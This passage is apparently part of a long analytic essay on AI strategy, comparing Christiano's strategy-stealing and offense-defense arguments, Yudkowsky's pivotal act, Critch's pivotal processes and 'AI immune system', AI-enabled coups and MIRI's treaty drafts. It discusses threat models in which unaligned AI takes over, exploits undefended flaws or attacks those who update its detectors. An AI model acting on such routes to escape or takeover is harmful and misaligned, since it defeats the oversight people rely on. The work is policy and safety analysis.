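This calculation probably underestimates the defenders, since similar AIs are likely to find similar flaws. An attacker with a weaker model than the defenders' might find almost none of the remaining flaws. A head start would then help the defenders a great deal, but they have to use it before attackers get a better model. Yudkowsky expects rivals to catch up within months or a couple of years.

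Christiano had already set out a more general version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in a symmetrical game where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had one, the first player could make any move and then follow that strategy as though going second, and both players would win, which is impossible. Christiano's assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, people with aligned AI and similar resources could do something comparable and gain about as much. If the assumption holds and most AI is aligned, people keep most of the influence without anyone having to seize control first.

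A critic showed with a simple game that the assumption can fail even when both sides have the same moves. Player A may press a button, pass or surrender, and then player B has the same choices. Whoever presses the button has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both players. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. Both players value their own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0, but A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's victory at 0.

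If A passes, B will press, because pressing gives B 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 rather than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. That leaves A with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Pressing first would give A 1.8, but surrendering gives A 2, so A surrenders. A loses because A minds ruin more than B does, and people would probably be at the same disadvantage against an AI that didn't care what happened to them.

One reply to Christiano's list gave three practical cases in which aligned AI would leave free energy for an unaligned one to exploit. In the first, people don't trust their AI enough to let it act. They might refuse to let a supposedly aligned AGI secure their nuclear weapons systems or improve itself, while a hostile AGI would attempt such things without permission. Trust could grow as the AI built a good record, but people would still need a reliable way to judge its alignment, so this case depends on the research described above.

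In the second case, the defence breaks laws or norms. The only protection against hostile self-replicating machines might be defensive ones that spread through the biosphere, harm wildlife and cross national borders. Governments would find it very hard to approve this in advance. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes the same point about law in general, which defensive AI has to obey and hostile AI doesn't. The post still favours many layers of defence, but warns that an attacker who wins in any one domain sufficient for takeover can break the defences in all the others.

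The third case is the hardest to answer, because destroying something and protecting it can be different tasks. No one wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, so an aligned AI can't use up that opportunity by doing it first. It has to stop others from doing it, which may be far harder. Even in software, finding one flaw in an operating system is a different task from proving that whole classes of flaw are absent. Nielsen notes that relatively simple offensive technologies can be very difficult to defend against, and that offense and defense need not be evenly matched.

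Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, concludes from similar arguments that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to be enough. He thinks the feasible options may all be extreme, such as forcibly preventing everyone from creating AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people can no longer correct.

AISI's simulated network gives some idea of how much free energy ordinary computer systems contain. Its designers had tried to leave no way in, but two models found one in almost every run. The network's owners could have used the same models to find the weakness first, so the result both supports Christiano's mechanism and shows why it is needed. But the test measured only attack, and defence also depends on how quickly people make and install repairs. They may have little time, since models went from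 failing in every run to succeeding in almost every run within one generation.

Success in cybersecurity would still be weak evidence about far stronger systems, partly because software is unusually easy to defend. Fixes are easy to copy, and few people object to them. A much more capable AI might use flaws that no current model can find, or attack through biology instead of computers. Biological defenses include screening orders for genetic material and controlling the equipment that makes it, which requires cooperation from laboratories and governments around the world. Vaccines also take far longer to distribute than software updates.

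Another reader of Christiano's list thought that such cases might be the main point of disagreement between supporters of gradual risk reduction and supporters of a pivotal act. If people can use up some of the free energy only by drastic means, doing so looks much like a pivotal act. If there is no acceptable way to use it up, someone has to prevent an equally capable unaligned AI from existing, which is what Yudkowsky wanted a pivotal act to achieve.

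## One laboratory's overwhelming power against action by many institutions

In disagreement 6 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that even if somebody has to stop careless developers from building unaligned AI, an AI laboratory may be the wrong body to do it. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all other actors, including states. It then uses this power for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers.

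Christiano doubts that anyone outside the laboratory would see a pivotal act as limited. A laboratory that can take computers from governments against their will could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly regard it as a threat to their existence. MIRI's policy of giving the AI only the capabilities its task requires might weaken this argument, since a machine that could only destroy chips would not let its owners rule the world. But armies also depend on chips, and a foreign government would struggle to confirm that the owners could not extend the machine's abilities.

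Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied the same danger inside a country in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that replaces them removes this check. The paper warns about AI systems loyal to a single leader, loyalties secretly built into AI systems, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. A laboratory preparing a pivotal act would want sole access, because its plan works best while nobody else has comparable AI.

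Governments that see such a threat coming have good reason to act early, since they may be helpless once the laboratory succeeds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists war and misalignment among the risks of a US national AI project.

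Sabotage only works if a state notices the project in time, and a fast enough laboratory might escape it. But if states can and will sabotage dangerous projects, they can already delay them without a laboratory's help, which weakens Yudkowsky's case for relying on one.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, how effectively governments would respond and how "toxic" such a plan is. This view is compatible with his low opinion of how the world would handle AI risk, because a government can neglect a speculative danger to everyone for years and still react quickly to a company that threatens its own authority.

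Christiano ends by comparing the two plans' odds of success. He grants that persuading governments to restrict AI would be a historically unusual success. But before a laboratory can impose the same restrictions, it has to build an AI that, in Yudkowsky's own view, will very probably destroy the world. Anyone who still prefers the laboratory must be extremely confident that ordinary policy will fail. Christiano says this confidence might be justified in someone who knew much more about government than he does, but that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to. He thinks the chance of policy success is much higher than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival.

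That comparison leaves out the chance that humanity survives once AI is restricted, which matters because restrictions only give people more time to solve alignment. If the policy succeeds with probability p, and humanity then survives with probability q, the overall chance of survival is at least p × q. If p is 10% and q is 50%, humanity has at least a 5% chance. If q is instead 5%, because the restrictions would probably collapse before anyone solved alignment, the policy adds only half a percentage point. Yudkowsky could therefore accept Christiano's view of politics and still expect extinction. But destroying the world's GPUs would also only give people more time, and the laboratory would need to have aligned a very powerful AI before it could start.

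### Critch's case against planning to use force

Two months before Christiano published his list, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) considers a laboratory that intends to shut down all other AGI projects by force. It might hack their computers, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, run mass media campaigns against them, or threaten to do such things.

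Critch expects this laboratory to have trouble with its own staff. It has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and such people find it hard to cooperate with outsiders in good faith. As the team grows, its members start to suspect newcomers of disloyalty to the plan. If the team ever gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves. Staff also change jobs, so other companies will learn of the plan. Those companies will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks.

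Critch gives no examples of organisations where this happened, so his argument depends on how plausible the psychology seems. He was relieved that the successful laboratories of 2022, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not appear to have such plans, but the companies raced anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a collective action problem in which even developers who worry about catastrophe keep going. It cites Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him. A laboratory doesn't stop the race by giving up the idea of a pivotal act, although a known plan to destroy competitors' hardware could easily make the race worse.

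Critch also disputes the reasoning behind such plans. Its premises are that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them probably will. Critch accepts both, except that he would replace "the first group" with "the world" in the second. But he rejects the conclusion that the first group must destroy everyone else's hardware, because it could get help. On the way to AGI, the group will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral, influential people who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those people can then help regulate AI.

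A commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts have not overlooked outsiders but are much more pessimistic about persuading them. The commenter added that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. If the commenter is right, the argument for force contains no logical error but rests on a doubtful premise about politics, the same premise Christiano objects to.

A project can also combine force and persuasion. Another commenter described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a group with less of one needs more of the other, and Critch liked the idea. The trade-off gives a further reason to seek allies, since a project with wide political support can manage with a weaker AI, which is safer to test and align.

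### The AI immune system

Critch does want humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example with electromagnetic pulse devices, which disable electronics without an explosion. But he objects to AGI developers planning the destruction. He developed this idea in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published on 17 June 2022, two days before Christiano's list. A pivotal outcome is a change in the world large enough to make humanity much safer, however it comes about. A pivotal process reaches such an outcome through separate steps by many institutions.

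Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a network of EMP emitters physically shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them, and various states installed them in their own territory. Critch asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the outcome would be sufficient, and admits that the details need a lot of work.

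Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but concludes that no actor should try to change the world alone, because doing so would require so much dangerous power. He argues that many institutions could instead proceed piece by piece. They would also cause less alarm and would not have to recruit developers who think like "villains", a term he takes from the alignment researcher John Wentworth.

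Yudkowsky replied that Critch's example sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, and who would make sure it stayed friendly to its citizens. He said he used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about such things being scary.

The questions are good, but using the word "dictatorship" assumes part of the answer. In Critch's version, each state could control the emitters on its own territory, as it controls its own police. If a state refused to join, the others would have to coerce it, because a rogue AI could run there. A pivotal process therefore needs less force than a pivotal act, but it may still need some.

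The detection system could also make mistakes or be hacked. If it checked 100,000 data centres every hour and wrongly raised the alarm once in a million checks, it would make 876 million checks a year and raise more than two false alarms a day. Each false alarm could destroy a legitimate business's computers. A commenter who worked on hardware and software systems sketched a safer design. Computers exposed to outside traffic would send alerts in a fixed format to an isolated supervisor, and people would review each alert before anyone acted. This would make the system harder to hack, but it could still fail to recognise a rogue AI.

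Another participant pointed out that making detection more accurate brings risk. A detector that is never updated must work for all future AI, but if the designers do update it, an AI can attack the people who write the updates. The commenter with the hardware background also wondered what would happen if a system in the United States flagged a possible rogue AI in China or Russia.

Bensinger of MIRI objected to relying on many actors. He would accept such a process if it proved most likely to succeed, but he worried that extra steps and participants would cause delays, add points of failure and hide a plan's flaws. If a plan needs twelve institutions, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing its part, the plan has only a 28% chance of success.

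The objection applies to Critch more than to Christiano. An immune system with a gap in one large country may fail completely, whereas each of Christiano's measures can help even if the others fail. Critch still wants a particular large change and asks who should bring it about. Christiano thinks looking for single pivotal acts produces unrealistic stories about the future and about what laboratories should do. He doesn't require his measures to together produce an outcome chosen in advance.

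Bensinger also distinguished two meanings of "safer": causing less harm directly and reducing harm overall. In early 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration blocked COVID-19 tests, which reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing caused far more harm. Similarly, a cautious AGI project might avoid causing a disaster itself but be too slow to prevent one. Bensinger expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of somebody working out how to build one, unless a pivotal act or process was completed first. He also expected careful projects to already be slower than careless ones. Critch's process would therefore have to do most of its work before AGI arrives.

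He also complained about stigma. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act. If people treat the subject as villainous, nobody will have thought carefully about how to perform one, and a project may rush into a bad plan at the last minute. *the thing where it keeps being literally him doing this stuff* makes the related complaint that effective altruists and rationalists avoided thinking about pivotal acts for years.

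Whether Bensinger is right depends on how much harm the discussion does. If a pivotal act is necessary in 10% of cases, and preparation raises the chance of success in those cases from 5% to 15%, preparation adds one percentage point to humanity's overall chance of survival. It would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of survival by more than about 1.1 points in the other 90% of cases. But most of the harm Critch describes comes from laboratories that intend to use force. Researchers outside the laboratories could analyse pivotal acts without causing much of that harm, although Critch fears that even joking about such acts can frighten people.

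Another commenter thought that a laboratory's initial attitude hardly matters. Once the laboratory has an aligned AGI, its owners will ask the AGI for advice, and it will talk them out of a pivotal act if acting alone is a mistake, or persuade them to carry one out if that is the best option. Since everyone can predict this, the commenter didn't expect the laboratory's intentions to affect the race either. This assumes that the owners will take good advice, and that rivals trust both the AGI and the people it serves. A rival who distrusts either still has a reason to race, and may start years before there is an AGI to consult. The commenter conceded that a pivotal process could come first, but thought a Manhattan Project to solve alignment had much better odds.

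### MIRI turns to governments

A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* complained that nobody had named a process as concrete as the usual example of a pivotal act, depriving every other actor of the hardware to build AGI. MIRI (2024) has since proposed one itself, an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, in a strategy update that put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI wrote that until recently it had placed much more hope in stopping the spread of AGI with the help of aligned AI.

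In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective international treaty shutting AI down, and that anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". MIRI's *The Problem* rejects the idea that the "right" people need to build superintelligence before the "wrong" people do. MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it.

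The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* contains a first version of the treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets up a council of fifteen states that takes most decisions by majority vote, with fixed seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's technical governance team, proposed a council that initially consists of the United States and China, which must agree on everything. The council is small because an agreement with fewer decision-makers is easier to adapt quickly.

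This later draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring. Owners must move a cluster of chips into a monitored facility if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so even at full speed an unmonitored cluster of that size would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

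The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would defeat the limits on hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years at that rate, the same cluster could need only 27 days to match what a 10^24-operation run achieves today.

These rules answer most of the questions Yudkowsky had asked Critch. Inspectors would monitor large chip clusters but not ordinary home computers. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries that try to build superintelligence would first face measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If all else fails, or in an emergency, signatories may carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. In Critch's terms, the plan is a pivotal process, and it specifies the coercive measures that signatories may use.

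MIRI also expects governments to reach a halt in stages. The United States and China might begin by promising not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs, and later negotiate binding limits. Each step looks like the modest measures that Christiano favours, but MIRI values these steps because they could lead to a halt.

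MIRI now agrees with Christiano in preferring traditional policy influence to a laboratory with overwhelming power, but only one of its two reasons for the change supports his argument. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, policymakers and the public were more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected. That suggests Yudkowsky had been too confident in his judgments about politics, as Christiano said. The other reason is that MIRI had lost hope of technical solutions arriving in time. Yudkowsky and Soares even think humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting alignment. Christiano never argued for this, and he still expects AI to help with alignment.

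MIRI has not become optimistic about policy either. In 2024 it called its efforts "very unlikely to save us", though better than any other plan it knew. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps two years. Yudkowsky's worry about proliferation therefore remains, but he now wants governments to deal with it.

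Christiano's worry about concentrated power also remains. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse, because one to ten people at a private company might control an aligned superintelligence with little public oversight. Christiano makes a similar argument against a decisive strategic advantage. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the United States and China can each veto the council's decisions, but smaller countries would have to trust both.

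Some people want many institutions to build advanced AI together rather than stop building it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an essay recommending that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, in which several companies in several countries would move slowly towards superintelligence. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work.

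*Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argues that even a democratic joint project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, would probably turn out much worse than if MIRI had built superintelligence in 2010, partly because key staff would still end up in a position to seize power. Several companies working in the open would be harder for one small group to capture, but an alignment failure could begin at any of them.
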